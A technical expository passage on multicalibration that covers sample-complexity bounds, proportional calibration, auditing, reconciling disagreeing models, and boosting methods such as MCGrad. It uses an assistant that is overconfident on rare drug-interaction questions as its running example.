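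This weighting is a good way to avoid chasing noise, but the error on the drug questions is about 23 times the standard error expected from a calibrated assistant, which is too large to be noise. The 6.9 means that an error of 6.9 points across all 10,000 questions would be equally strong evidence of miscalibration, though it would not be equally bad for the pharmacist. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that when calibration is poor, their weighting tends to suppress the errors of small groups, and they expect users to fix the large problems first. An evaluator who wants to know how badly a group fares can report its unweighted error with a margin of uncertainty, and ignore groups for which the margin is too wide.

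### What many overlapping groups cost

The calculation for drug questions concerns one group that the evaluator already has in mind. Training a predictor that is calibrated on a whole collection of groups can take far more data, and until 2026 nobody knew how much more. Collina and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, settled the question, apart from logarithmic factors. If ε is the tolerated error, the number of cases has to grow as

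$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^{3}}$$

compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes eight times as many cases instead of four.

Ordinary calibration requires relatively few cases because a predictor can give the overall average every time, and estimating one average to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² cases. With a short, fixed list of groups, the number of cases needed still grows as 1/ε². Ten overlapping groups divide the population into at most 1,024 cells, and the predictor can give each cell's average. But each added group can double the number of cells, and with it the number of cases needed, so this method soon becomes impractical.

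The extra factor of 1/ε appears when the list of groups may grow, even quite slowly, as the tolerance shrinks. To prove their lower bound, Collina and colleagues construct a population with about 1/ε kinds of case, whose probabilities rise in uneven steps. They choose the groups so that any predictor with a small error on all of them must be nearly right about most kinds of case. This takes on the order of 1/ε² cases for each of the roughly 1/ε kinds, or 1/ε³ in total. Every kind is rare, making up roughly a fraction ε of the population.

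No method can do better on such data, even one that randomises its predictions. The best earlier lower bound, 1/ε^2.5, applied only to predictors that don't randomise. Collina and colleagues also show that 1/ε³ cases are enough, using a method that learns from one case at a time and averages the prediction rules it used along the way. The resulting predictor is randomised, so two patients with identical records could receive different probabilities, which a hospital might find hard to defend.

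Their ε also limits a group's error multiplied by its share, as in the second rule in the table. Guaranteeing an error of at most 5 points in a group with a 2% share therefore requires ε = 0.001. Lowering ε from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies the number of cases needed by 125,000 in the worst case. An evaluator who only cares about one known group doesn't need that many, since 18,600 random cases are enough to measure the error on the drug questions.

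Predicting more than a probability takes even more data. A hospital planning its beds may want to know a patient's expected length of stay, how much it could vary, and how likely a very long stay is. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that predicting k such linked quantities together, for k ≥ 2, takes about 1/ε^(k+2) cases, where ε is the tolerated error, again with matching upper and lower bounds. For the mean, variance and skewness (a measure of how lopsided the distribution is), k is 3, so halving the tolerated error takes 32 times as many cases.

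The hospital can't avoid this by predicting the variance alone. Suppose half the patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two. The variance is zero in each group but 0.25 for all patients together. To be calibrated in both groups, the hospital must predict zero for everyone, which is wrong for the combined group. Predicting the mean as well separates the two kinds of patient and removes the conflict.

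### When the outcome itself is rare

An error tolerance that is the same for every group can still be too loose for groups with a low base rate. Suppose a hospital allows predictions to be off by one percentage point. A prediction of 39% makes little difference for patients with a 40% risk, but a prediction of 1% for patients with a 2% risk is half the true figure. If the hospital offers a scan to everyone with a predicted risk above 1.5%, no one in the second group will be offered one.

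La Cava, Lett and Wan (2022), in *Proportional Multicalibration*, point out that a multicalibrated model can have a higher percentage error in groups with lower base rates. Doctors who notice may trust the model for some groups but not others, which calibration within groups was supposed to prevent. Their alternative, proportional multicalibration, limits error as a percentage of each group's risk. With a 10% tolerance, predictions may be off by 4 percentage points for a group with a 40% risk, but by only 0.1 points for a group with a 1% risk.

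The main cost is data. These are the numbers of cases needed from inside a group to estimate its rate with 95% confidence:

| Rate in the group | To within 1 percentage point | To within 10% of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | about 9,200 | about 580 |
| 1% | about 380 | about 38,000 |

Checking an absolute tolerance takes fewer cases when the outcome is rare, because the tolerance is loose relative to a low rate. Under a proportional tolerance, the group with the rare outcome needs 66 times as many cases as the group with the common one. If that group also makes up only 2% of the population, a random sample would have to include about 1.9 million people to contain enough of its members.

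As the rate approaches zero, the requirement becomes impossible to check. Guy and colleagues describe how to adapt their own measure to proportional errors and mention a version by La Cava and colleagues with a floor, a chosen probability below which the permitted error stops shrinking. With a floor of 1% and a tolerance of 10%, a patient with a predicted risk of 0.1% may again have an error of 0.1 percentage points, as large as the prediction. The floor determines how rare an outcome can be before this protection is lost, so a hospital should set it according to the risk at which it would treat a patient differently.

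### Whether anyone can audit the distance

An auditor might try to measure the distance to multicalibration, which is how much the predictions would have to change to become perfectly multicalibrated, instead of measuring errors group by group. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* that in some cases the auditor cannot determine this distance from any finite sample, however much computing power they have.

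The proof uses an example with three equally common kinds of case, such as questions that are only medical, only legal, or both. The two groups to protect, medical questions and legal questions, overlap. Suppose an assistant always states 50% confidence, but gets 80% of the purely medical questions right, 80% of the purely legal ones, and 20% of those that are both. Its accuracy is 50% in each group, so it is perfectly multicalibrated and its distance is zero.

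Now suppose its accuracy on purely legal questions is 80.1%. Accuracy on legal questions as a whole is then 50.05%, so stating 50% is no longer perfectly multicalibrated. Stating 50.05% for all legal questions would fix that group but make the stated accuracy wrong for the medical group, because the questions in the overlap belong to both. The only perfectly multicalibrated predictor left states the true accuracy for each kind of question, which differs from 50% by 30 points on average. The distance to perfect multicalibration therefore jumps from 0 to 30 points, however small the change in accuracy. No audit can tell the two situations apart, because no sample can prove that an accuracy is exactly 80% rather than very slightly more.

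This seems mainly a problem with demanding perfection. An auditor who tolerates an error of a tenth of a point in each group would pass the assistant in both situations. But small errors within groups can also be misleading. If accuracy on purely legal questions were 90%, the assistant would be off by 5 points on legal questions and by nothing on medical ones, yet its stated confidence would still be 33 points away from that of any perfectly multicalibrated predictor.

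Derhake and colleagues therefore propose a smoothed distance that doesn't jump. They prove that it equals the distance to a predictor calibrated on the groups and all their intersections. In the example, the smoothed distance is about 30 points in both situations, because questions that are both medical and legal now count as their own group.

Smoothing makes an audit possible in principle, but it brings back the problem of rare groups. Forty yes-or-no attributes divide the population into about a trillion cells. Suppose a predictor assigns everybody a probability of 50%. The smoothed distance is zero if every outcome is a coin toss, but 50 points if the outcome is certain in half of the cells and impossible in the rest. An auditor can't tell which is true until she has seen several cases from the same cell, and it takes roughly a million random cases before even two are likely to share one.

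When there are few cells and none is tiny, an audit becomes feasible. Derhake and colleagues prove that a number of cases inversely proportional to the smallest cell's share is sufficient. They also suggest collecting several outcomes for the same case, such as by asking several doctors whether an X-ray shows a broken bone. If the doctors always agree about each X-ray but the model gives 50% for all of them, the model is missing something. This can work for an assistant that answers the same question repeatedly, but a hospital can't observe the same patient's next ten years more than once.

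Even the ordinary worst-group measure, as Derhake and colleagues define it, multiplies each group's error by its share. They explain that otherwise a group too rare to appear in any realistic sample could determine the result. Nobody can audit such a group from a random sample, but an auditor who knows about the drug questions can find more of them.

### Sampling more rare cases, or borrowing from related ones

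An evaluator can oversample drug questions by labelling 370 of them directly, which saves about 18,200 labels compared with waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. This assumes that she can recognise the group before she labels its cases, so it doesn't help with groups nobody has thought of. It also assumes that the extra cases resemble those that come up in actual use. Exam questions about drug interactions are easy to collect in bulk, but an assistant may do better on them than on a patient's description of the pills they have at home.

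Oversampled data also need reweighting. If half of the sample is drug questions, the assistant's accuracy in the sample is 66%, compared with 90% in use. Recalibrating the assistant's overall confidence on that sample without reweighting would make it far too low for everyday questions.

Haghtalab and colleagues also study a version of multicalibration that measures each group's error within the group, without multiplying by the group's share. The number of cases they prove sufficient grows in proportion to the number of groups, rather than to its logarithm. Collecting that many cases is practical for ten groups chosen by a hospital, but not for 3.7 million groups.

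When no more cases exist, an evaluator can borrow strength, which means combining a group's few cases with evidence from a related group. Suppose she has only ten drug questions, of which the assistant got four right. The assistant gets 91% of other medical questions right, and she gives that figure the weight of twenty more questions. Her estimate for drug questions is then (4 + 18.2)/30, or 74%. If drug questions were as easy as other medical questions, borrowing would cut the standard error of her estimate from 9 points to 3. But the true accuracy on drug questions is 41%, so her estimate is 33 points too high, while the ten questions alone would have given 40%. Borrowing assumes that the groups are alike, so when a rare group is unusual, borrowing pulls its estimate toward the majority's accuracy.

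Cases can also be pooled across confidence levels. Detommaso and colleagues found that corrections tend to overfit because a single group at a single confidence level may contain very few cases. They instead correct all of a group's answers up to a chosen confidence level, or all those above it, so each correction uses more cases. They prove that perfect multicalibration means the same thing under either scheme, provided accuracy changes smoothly with stated confidence. But with limited data, pooling works best if neighbouring confidence levels have similar errors, since opposite errors can cancel when pooled.

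Fedorova and colleagues pooled a language model's answers across topics and grouped them by features of its written reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. Among computer-security answers with about 76% confidence, the model got only 50% right when it had considered several plausible answers in its reasoning, and 91% otherwise. Correcting confidence for such reasoning groups, without using topic labels, also improved calibration across topics, including the worst-calibrated one.

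Grouping answers by the signs of doubt in their reasoning can help with a rare topic, because answers on every other topic help to estimate the correction. The method relies on a given sign of doubt meaning much the same whatever the subject. If the assistant reasoned about rare drug interactions as confidently as it does about everyday questions, its answers on both would fall into the same groups, and the drug answers would keep their 90% confidence even if they were wrong more often.

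## Whether comparing two models can settle the choice of reference class

Multicalibration requires somebody to choose the groups, or at least the kind of rule that defines them. Comparing two models can reveal a group that nobody listed, the cases where their predictions disagree. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert argue that this makes the reference class problem much less serious for anyone who makes many predictions.

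Roth and Tolbert distinguish the individual reference class problem, which Alfred's judge faced, from the reference class problem at scale, which concerns whole models. Suppose a hospital has two models that predict which patients will be readmitted within 12 weeks, and it sends nurses to visit those at highest risk. Both models match the observed rates to within ε in every group the hospital has checked, but their predictions differ by more than ε for at least a fraction ε of patients. The records give the hospital no reason to prefer either model, yet the choice determines who gets a visit. They claim that the hospital can always get out of this position, because it can use the disagreement to improve at least one of the models.

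### Equally accurate models that disagree

Models with about the same overall accuracy can make different predictions for the same person, which machine learning researchers call predictive multiplicity. Chang, Diana and Tolbert (2024) describe a medical case in *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference*. Guidelines recommended aspirin for people at high risk of heart disease but not for those at low risk. Doctors could choose among three validated risk scores, each built from different data. For at least 60% of the patients who might receive aspirin, the recommendation depended on which score the doctor used. The scores agreed more often about men than about women.

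Roth and Tolbert also use multiplicity to argue against Buchholz. They argue that if deep neural networks found the right reference class, equally accurate networks should not disagree as often as they do.

Chang and colleagues claim that predictive multiplicity is equivalent to the reference class problem, so that an algorithm for one solves the other. They rely on Dawid's theorem that two forecasters who are both calibrated on every subset a computer could pick out must agree in the limit of an infinite sequence of cases. But Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, point out that two such forecasters can differ substantially on any finite set of data, which is all that a hospital has.

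### How two models correct each other

Roth and colleagues therefore give a procedure, Reconcile, for finite data. Its two settings are ε, the largest difference that counts as agreement, and α, the share of cases below which the remaining disagreement is acceptable.

1. Find the cases where the two predictions differ by more than ε. If they make up less than α of the total, stop.
2. Split them into the cases where model A is higher and the cases where model B is higher.
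3. In each part, compare each model's average prediction with the observed rate.
4. Pick the part and the model for which a correction would lower the Brier score most. Shift all of that model's predictions in that part by the same amount, so that their average matches the observed rate.
5. Return to step 1.

Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients and sets both ε and α to 0.05:

| Patients | Number | Model A | Model B | Readmitted |
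|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher | 600 | 40% | 20% | 22% |
| B higher | 400 | 10% | 30% | 12% |
| Models agree | 9,000 | same as B | same as A | as predicted |

The models are almost equally accurate, with Brier scores less than 0.001 apart, but they disagree about 10% of patients. Model A's error on the 600 patients adds the most to its Brier score, so Reconcile lowers those predictions by 18 points, to 22%. That is within five points of model B's 20%, so the models now agree about these patients. The disputed group shrinks to 400 patients, or 4% of the total, and the procedure stops.

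Without the split in step 2, model A could be higher for half of the disputed patients and lower for the other half, so the two models' average predictions could be identical and both match the observed rate. Within each part, the same model is always higher by more than ε, so the averages also differ by more than ε. The observed rate can't be within ε/2 of both, so at least one model is wrong by more than ε/2 on average.

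The larger part contains at least half of the disputed cases, so its share of the total is at least α/2. As in multicalibration, a correction lowers the Brier score by the group's share times its squared error. Each round therefore lowers one model's score by at least

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}$$

The published version also rounds the corrections, which at worst halves this amount, but the number of rounds is still limited.

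This seems to contradict the many experiments that found predictive multiplicity. Roth and colleagues explain that researchers in those experiments looked for the best model of a fixed type, such as decision trees up to a certain depth. Several trees within that limit can tie for best. Reconcile can produce a model outside the fixed type, because its output is a tree followed by a list of corrections.

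### Rounds and data

Roth and Tolbert set α equal to ε and illustrate the cost with two models whose squared error E is at most 0.1. They want the final models to agree to within five points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05). The number of rounds and the number of data points then scale as

$$\frac{E}{\varepsilon^3}=800 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\sqrt{E}\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{3.5}}\approx 34{,}000$$

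Neither figure depends on how complicated the models are or how much the hospital records about each patient. But both leave out constants, and the exact limit that Roth and colleagues prove is 25,600 rounds for these settings. The 34,000 figure also applies only if the hospital reuses its data with special statistical safeguards. With a fresh sample in each round, the corresponding formula gives about 960,000.

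In practice, Reconcile needs far fewer rounds than its proven limit. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models for tasks such as predicting new arrests, credit risk and income. It always stopped within seven rounds, although the proven limits ranged from 344 to 5,256, and it nearly always eliminated the disagreement. But they set ε to 0.2, so two models that gave a patient risks of 10% and 29% would have counted as agreeing.

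More than two models can be reconciled by starting with one pair and then reconciling the result with each remaining model in turn. On one income dataset, the final squared error was 0.146 with the models in one order and 0.155 in another. A hospital that reconciles its models this way still has to choose an order, and its predictions may depend on that choice.

### A rare group among the disputed cases

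"Almost everywhere" still allows large errors for some patients, such as the 400 left over in the example. Model B still predicts a 30% risk for them, but only 12% were readmitted. An 18-point gap among 400 patients is too large to be due to chance, but Reconcile stops because the group falls below its 5% threshold.

A group that makes up 2% of cases can therefore fall entirely within the share on which the two models still disagree. For example, the assistant states 90% confidence for everything, while a better system states 91% for everyday questions and 41% for rare drug interactions. They differ by more than five points only on the drug questions, which are 2% of the total. With ε = α = 0.05, Reconcile stops before making any corrections.

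With both settings at 0.01, Reconcile would correct the assistant in its first round. The same formulas give 100,000 rounds and about 9.5 million data points, again leaving out constants. An evaluator who already had drug interactions on her list could measure the error with about 18,600 random questions. Even at these settings, the guarantee allows the models to disagree on almost 1% of all cases, and those could include nearly half of the drug questions.

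Roth and colleagues derive a limit on how far two reconciled models can differ in their average prediction for any group. If μ is the group's share, the limit is α/μ + ε. In percentage points, this allows:

| Group share | ε = α = 0.05 | ε = α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 3 |
| 20% | 30 | 6 |
| 5% | any | 21 |
| 2% | any | 51 |
| 0.5% | any | any |

These are worst cases, and Behzad and colleagues think it unlikely that the few remaining disagreements would be concentrated in one subgroup. That would be reasonable if disagreements were random, but there are signs that they aren't. The heart-risk scores disagreed more for women. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, cite earlier work that found that disagreement among equally good models disproportionately affects minority groups. These findings concern models that had not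 been reconciled, so they don't show which people the models would still disagree about after reconciliation.

A hospital can check who is left over, at least for groups of reasonable size. Adu Bonsu (2026), in *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, compared how well two models of deaths in intensive care ranked patients by risk in each of 158 subgroups. In nine subgroups, the gap between the models was distinguishable from a minimum set in advance, but only one, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, had enough members for a reliable conclusion. Cardiac patients aged 80 or over scored highest on an index that combined the gap with the group's death rate, but there were too few of them to be sure. One model was also less accurate overall, which may explain some of the gap.

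### Agreement on a wrong answer

Reconcile can also create an error for a small group. Suppose that 60 of the 600 patients in the example have a rare heart condition. Of these, 40% were readmitted, compared with 20% of the other 540, which gives the overall rate of 22%. Model A originally gave all 600 patients a risk of 40%, which matched the readmission rate of the 60 heart patients. Reconcile lowered its predictions to 22% because they were too high on average. Both models now underestimate the heart patients' risk by 18 to 20 points. The Brier score has improved, but the models now agree, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

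The cases on which the two models disagree form a reference class like any other, and a correction based on their average can be wrong for many of them.

Behzad and colleagues offer a theorem meant to rule out this kind of harm. Under the theorem, if one model is accurate for a group, the other will be nearly as accurate for it after reconciliation, provided the group makes up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population. That minimum is 97% with their own settings, and still 26% with ε and α both set to 0.01.

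The theorem is also false as stated. Suppose that a group makes up 30% of patients, and that everyone in it is readmitted and nobody else is. Model A predicts a 100% risk for every patient and model B predicts 0%, so A is perfect for the group. Reconcile moves both models to 30% for everyone. The squared error in the group is then 0.49, well above the 0.26 that the theorem allows at the 0.01 settings. The proof relies on reconciliation never making a model less accurate overall, but it can still make a model less accurate for one group.

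Their experiment was more encouraging. They replaced one model's predictions for the second-largest racial group in each dataset with random numbers, and after reconciliation this model did almost as well for the group as the intact one. This suggests a good model can often correct a bad one, at least when the group is fairly large and the bad predictions are random. It is harder to correct a model that is wrong about a rare group in a consistent direction.

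Reconcile relies on disagreement between two models, so it cannot detect a mistake they share. If two assistants both state 90% for rare drug interactions, they agree, even though both are overconfident by 49 points. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) suggests that shared errors are common in at least one field. Its many similarly accurate models gave identical predictions for nearly 70% of people. The paper attributes the limited disagreement to errors that largely overlap.

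*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) cites a more hopeful pattern, that two independently trained models tend to disagree about as often as each is wrong. Where this holds, frequent agreement is evidence of accuracy. But the pattern describes averages, and a group that makes up 2% of cases can depart from it without much effect on the overall rates.

Models can agree closely even when they are bad at their task. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, start from an identity for the average squared difference D between two models:

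$$D = 2\,\bigl(\mathrm{MSE}_1+\mathrm{MSE}_2-2\,\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{avg}}\bigr)$$

MSE₁ and MSE₂ are the models' squared errors, and MSE_avg is the error of a model that averages their predictions. If averaging barely reduces the error, the two models' predictions must be close, however large the error is. Eaton and colleagues use this to prove that several standard training methods produce agreement without any coordination. For example, two teams might each combine many simple models into a larger one. If using twice as many would hardly improve accuracy, the teams' results must nearly agree. But suppose almost all the simple models are useless and one very rare one is perfect. Until a team draws the perfect one, adding more makes little difference, so both teams get nearly the same poor predictions.

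Haghighat and colleagues tested how much more accurate models become when they are made to agree. They applied their own version of pairwise reconciliation to sets of 25 models on four datasets. It cut the rate of disagreement by 91% to almost 100%, but reduced their measure of local error by only 1% to 5%. They conclude that reconciliation doesn't correct biases that the models share, and they add a separate step that compares each model's predictions with the outcomes of similar cases.

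Their measure makes the contrast look larger than it is. It averages the absolute difference between a prediction and the outcomes of 30 similar cases, each recorded as 0 or 1. A prediction of 50% gets an error of 0.5 even if exactly half of the similar cases had the outcome, so better calibration may hardly change the score. Replacing the average of the models' predictions with the share of models that voted yes, which tends to push predictions toward 0 or 1, improved the score by up to 29%.

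### What remains for one person

Roth and Tolbert accept that scale cannot remove the reference class problem for individuals. They claim that two equally good models cannot differ widely about a large share of people if neither model can be improved. Their proof supports this, which matters to an insurer or hospital that would otherwise have to choose a model arbitrarily. The proof does not rule out wide disagreement about a particular person or small group.

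Roth and colleagues discuss a man named Kasey, who is among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They say they can tell him nothing about his true probability, but they can promise that few people are in his position. That makes it practical for an institution to treat these people differently. It could refer their cases to a panel of experts, or use whichever prediction is more favourable to the person.

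This is a sensible use of disagreement, and it would help the 400 patients whom model B still overestimates, but not the 60 heart patients, because the two models' predictions agree for them.

Someone would have to raise the drug questions separately, and Roth and colleagues also describe a way to do that. They attach a fixed set of records to a model and let anyone contest it by naming a group. The model's owner checks the complaint against the records and corrects the model if the group's share times its average error is above a threshold. The number of complaints that n records can support grows exponentially with n, but the threshold shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/3). For the drug questions, the share times the error is 0.0098, so a successful complaint would need on the order of a million records, ignoring constants and logarithms. A pharmacist would also have to suspect already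 that the assistant was wrong about drug interactions.

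## Experiments that correct predictions group by group

A hospital can correct its risk predictions for a group by comparing them with the outcomes and adjusting them. But if it did this separately for smokers and for people over 70, it would get two different risks for a smoker over 70. Okoroafor points out that separate recalibration fails as soon as groups overlap or become too numerous to list. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoids this problem, but only experiments can show how much it improves real models.

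### Many models needed no correction

In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran that algorithm and the newer ones of Haghtalab and colleagues more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. Five datasets were tables of records, such as incomes and mortgage applications, two contained images, and two contained text. The models ranged from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters, very small by today's standards.

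The experiments compared three ways to use the same data: training a model on all of it with no further correction, adding a standard recalibration that ignores groups, and holding some data back from training to use for groupwise correction. The main measure was the calibration error of the worst-off group, usually computed with a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins.

On the tabular datasets, models that were well calibrated overall were mostly well calibrated within groups too. Neural networks, random forests and logistic regression gained little or nothing from groupwise correction. The main exception was the mortgage data, where correction reduced the worst group's error by 3 to 7 percentage points.

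A likely reason is that training already makes many of these corrections. A systematic error in a group raises the model's overall loss, so training tends to remove it if the model is flexible and its inputs include the group's attributes. But errors in rare groups add little to the loss. Correcting a 10-point error in a group that makes up 0.5% of the data lowers the Brier score by only 0.00005.

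Hansen and colleagues did test some small groups. They defined roughly ten to twenty overlapping groups per dataset, by attributes such as race, age and education, and left out any with a share below 0.5%. These were among the smallest:

| Group | People | Share | Approximate number in the test set | Standard error of the group's outcome rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married credit card holders over 60 (Taiwan) | 225 | 0.75% | 45 | 7 points |
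| Native American or Alaskan mortgage applicants (Texas) | 1,019 | 0.9% | 204 | 3 points |
| American Indians in the income data (California) | 1,294 | 0.7% | 259 | 3 points |

Forty-five people in the test set are too few to detect an error of a few points. The results also give only the size of the worst group's error, not which group it was or whether its predictions were too high or too low. The experiments are good evidence that common groups are often fine without correction, but they provide much less evidence about groups as rare as these.

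### What correction gained, and what it cost

Poorly calibrated models improved much more. One task used medical survey data to predict whether a household made at least ten medical visits. For naive Bayes, a simple method that treats attributes as independent, the original algorithm cut the worst group's error from 28.7 points to 10.4 and raised accuracy from 71.4% to 83.5%. Isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that ignores groups and never reverses the order of two predictions, did almost as well, cutting that error to 12.2 points and raising accuracy to 83.1%.

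These gains are less impressive than they look. The original algorithm ended with the same 10.4 points and 83.5% for all six kinds of model, probably because the best setting held back all the data for correction. In that case there was no trained model, and the algorithm started from 50% for everyone, so its final predictions would have depended only on which groups a household belonged to. Answering "no" every time would have been about as accurate, since 83% of households made fewer than ten visits.

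Something similar seems to have happened with the Californian income data. The chosen correction reduced a random forest's accuracy from 81.9% to 61.4%, and even the worst group's error rose from 4.6 to 6.3 points. Selecting a method by its worst-group calibration alone may therefore yield a predictor that provides very little information about individuals.

Holding data back from training can lower accuracy even when the correction works. For a neural network on the mortgage data, accuracy was highest when 10% of the training data went to correction, but the worst group's error was lowest at 40%. Accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower at 40% than at 10%. Using the same data for training and correction avoids this choice, but it seldom helped, because a neural network usually fits its training records so closely that few errors remain to correct. On the credit card data, reuse raised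 the worst group's error by 5 to 10 points compared with holding data back.

Groupwise correction was more useful for images and text, where it improved the worst group's error in five of six cases. For a model that detects tumours in lymph-node images, the error fell from 7 points to 2. But isotonic regression also helped in four of the six cases. For a model that detects toxic comments, isotonic regression cut the error from 6.0 points to 3.2, while the original algorithm cut it only to 4.3. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying standard methods like this first, since they are fast and need no tuning.

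### Boosting instead of a list of groups

Many engineers at Meta struggled to say which groups to protect. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only a list of features, such as age and country. Meta uses the method in hundreds of models.

MCGrad finds the groups with gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts cases by a few yes-or-no questions and makes a small adjustment to the predictions in each resulting set of cases, called a leaf. MCGrad then fits the next tree to the remaining errors. It also gives the trees the model's current prediction as an input, so a leaf can contain, for example, users under 25 in Brazil for whom the model predicts a probability above 80%. This is the kind of set used to test multicalibration.

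Adjusting the predictions can create errors at new stated values, so MCGrad runs another round with the adjusted predictions as input. It stops when another round would no longer improve the predictions on held-out data. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the original model unchanged.

To avoid fitting noise, MCGrad also restricts how small a leaf can be. By default, the stated probabilities in a leaf must satisfy

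$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\ge 20$$

In the running example, the assistant states 90% confidence on each of the 200 rare drug questions, so each adds 0.09 to the sum and together they add 18. No tree could give them their own leaf, even if their topic were among the features, because the leaf would need at least 23 more questions at the same confidence. For patients with a predicted risk of 1%, a leaf needs about 2,000 people. The rule is a reasonable safeguard, and the drug questions would easily pass with 100,000 questions in total instead of 10,000. But with limited data, automatic group-finding misses small groups, especially those with predictions near 0% or 100%.

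### What 24 of 27 models improved on

Meta compared MCGrad with Platt scaling in live tests of 27 models. Each test used the metric already selected for that model. The MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of the 27, and Meta put those versions into production.

Tax and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. This measure improved for the same number of models, 24, and did not change for the rest. They had exact figures for four models, whose gains ranged from 1.4% to 33.4%. The Brier score was available for three of these and fell by 0.45%, 1.56% and 7.24%.

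MCGrad can improve a ranking because its trees use the features again, while Platt scaling leaves the predictions in the same order. The live tests therefore show that the extra trees learned something useful that the production models had missed. The tests don't show which users benefited. Tax and colleagues also report no group-level calibration for these models, so we can't tell whether calibration improved within any group.

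On a second platform at Meta, overall ECE improved for 86% of 120 models, and the median change was a 54% drop. For the worst-affected tenth of models, ECE rose by at least 7.6%. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and traced most to mistakes in the data, such as training and test sets drawn from different populations.

Their tests on 11 public datasets do measure calibration by group. MCGrad had the lowest worst-group error on ten datasets when a computer generated a large collection of groups, but on only five when the groups were the ones Hansen and colleagues had named. One US census dataset with about 616,000 records shows the difference clearly. The figures use the measure of Guy and colleagues, which divides each group's error by the error expected from chance:

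| Method | What it used to find errors | Worst named group | Worst generated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 9.1 | 52.4 |
| Isotonic regression | Stated probabilities | 5.2 | 54.8 |
| Original algorithm | The named groups | 5.2 | 54.5 |
| Another tree method | The named groups | 2.9 | 54.9 |
| MCGrad | All features | 3.2 | 5.9 |

The tree method that received the list corrected the named groups slightly better than MCGrad did, but it did not reduce the error for the worst generated group. Supplying a list therefore still makes sense for anyone who knows which groups to protect, but others have good reason to search more widely. Even MCGrad's low figure gives little assurance about rare groups, because this measure gives their errors less weight.

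The results of Tax and colleagues seem to me compatible with those of Hansen and colleagues on isotonic regression, although Tax and colleagues say the two contradict each other. In the public tests, MCGrad corrected a logistic regression, which adds up the effects of separate attributes and can easily miss how they combine. MCGrad's trees could learn those combinations, and the largest datasets had 3.2 million records to learn from. On the smallest dataset, the medical survey with 11,079 records, MCGrad reduced the worst generated group's error only from 4.0 to 3.9, while isotonic regression reduced it to 3.6.

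### Whether repeated boosting settles down

Meta adopted MCGrad before anyone had proved that its rounds converge. Each round of MCGrad changes an input for the next, whereas ordinary boosting works on fixed inputs. In *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026) proved that MCGrad converges on the training data if each round fits its trees well enough. After T rounds, the smallest change between successive predictions is at most proportional to 1/√T. Once the predictions stop changing, no available tree can fit a pattern in the remaining errors, so the model is multicalibrated on every group those trees can define.

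That result doesn't cover new cases. For these, Haimovich and colleagues prove a limit on the error that shrinks in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{p}{n}\right)^{1/6}$$

where n is the number of records and p the number of basic rules, such as trees, that the method can combine. Halving the limit takes 64 times as many records and about four times as many rounds. Their experiments also confirm that it is necessary to stop early, because later rounds fit noise in the training data.

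Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, point out that this guarantee is an average over the possible checks, so a predictor could pass most checks and fail badly on the one for a rare group. They prove a guarantee that holds for every check, although it still multiplies a group's error by the group's share of the data.

They also round the predictions only once, at the end, so an engineer can choose the grid after the boosting is finished. The original algorithm rounds at every step, and a poorly chosen grid can make the predictions worse each time. They prove that the final rounding is necessary in general, because without it there may be almost no cases with exactly the same predicted value to compare. Rounding only once doesn't remove the need for data, because the trees have to be more complex instead.

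The method of Collina and colleagues, which needed the fewest cases, randomised its predictions. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon mention that Noarov and Roth have since achieved the same rate without randomisation.

*Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) brings many of these procedures into one framework. It shows that repeated boosting can calibrate predictions on a much richer collection of groups than the initial one, because the corrections build on one another.

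### Groups that matter and groups that help

Detommaso and colleagues brought groupwise correction to language models in 2024. They left the model unchanged and corrected a confidence score attached to its answers. One such score is the probability the model gives to "true" when it is shown a question with its proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. The algorithm then corrects this score for topics where it is too high or too low.

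Fedorova and colleagues extended this approach in October 2026 by distinguishing two reasons for including a group. In *externally important* groups, calibration is a goal in itself. Medical questions are an example, because people may act on the answers. *Internally important* groups help the algorithm find errors. For example, responses in which the model changed its answer halfway through may be wrong unusually often, though nobody needs a special guarantee for them.

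They tested the idea with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, on four sets of questions. A clustering program divided each set into 27 to 42 overlapping topics. A second language model read the reasoning behind each answer and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or checked a step by another method. This second model was not given the original question or told whether the answer was right.

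The computer-security answers mentioned earlier show what topics alone can miss. These are the test answers with 70% to 80% confidence after correction by topic:

| Reasoning | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered several plausible answers | about 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Did not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| All | about 87 | 76.1% | 74.7% |

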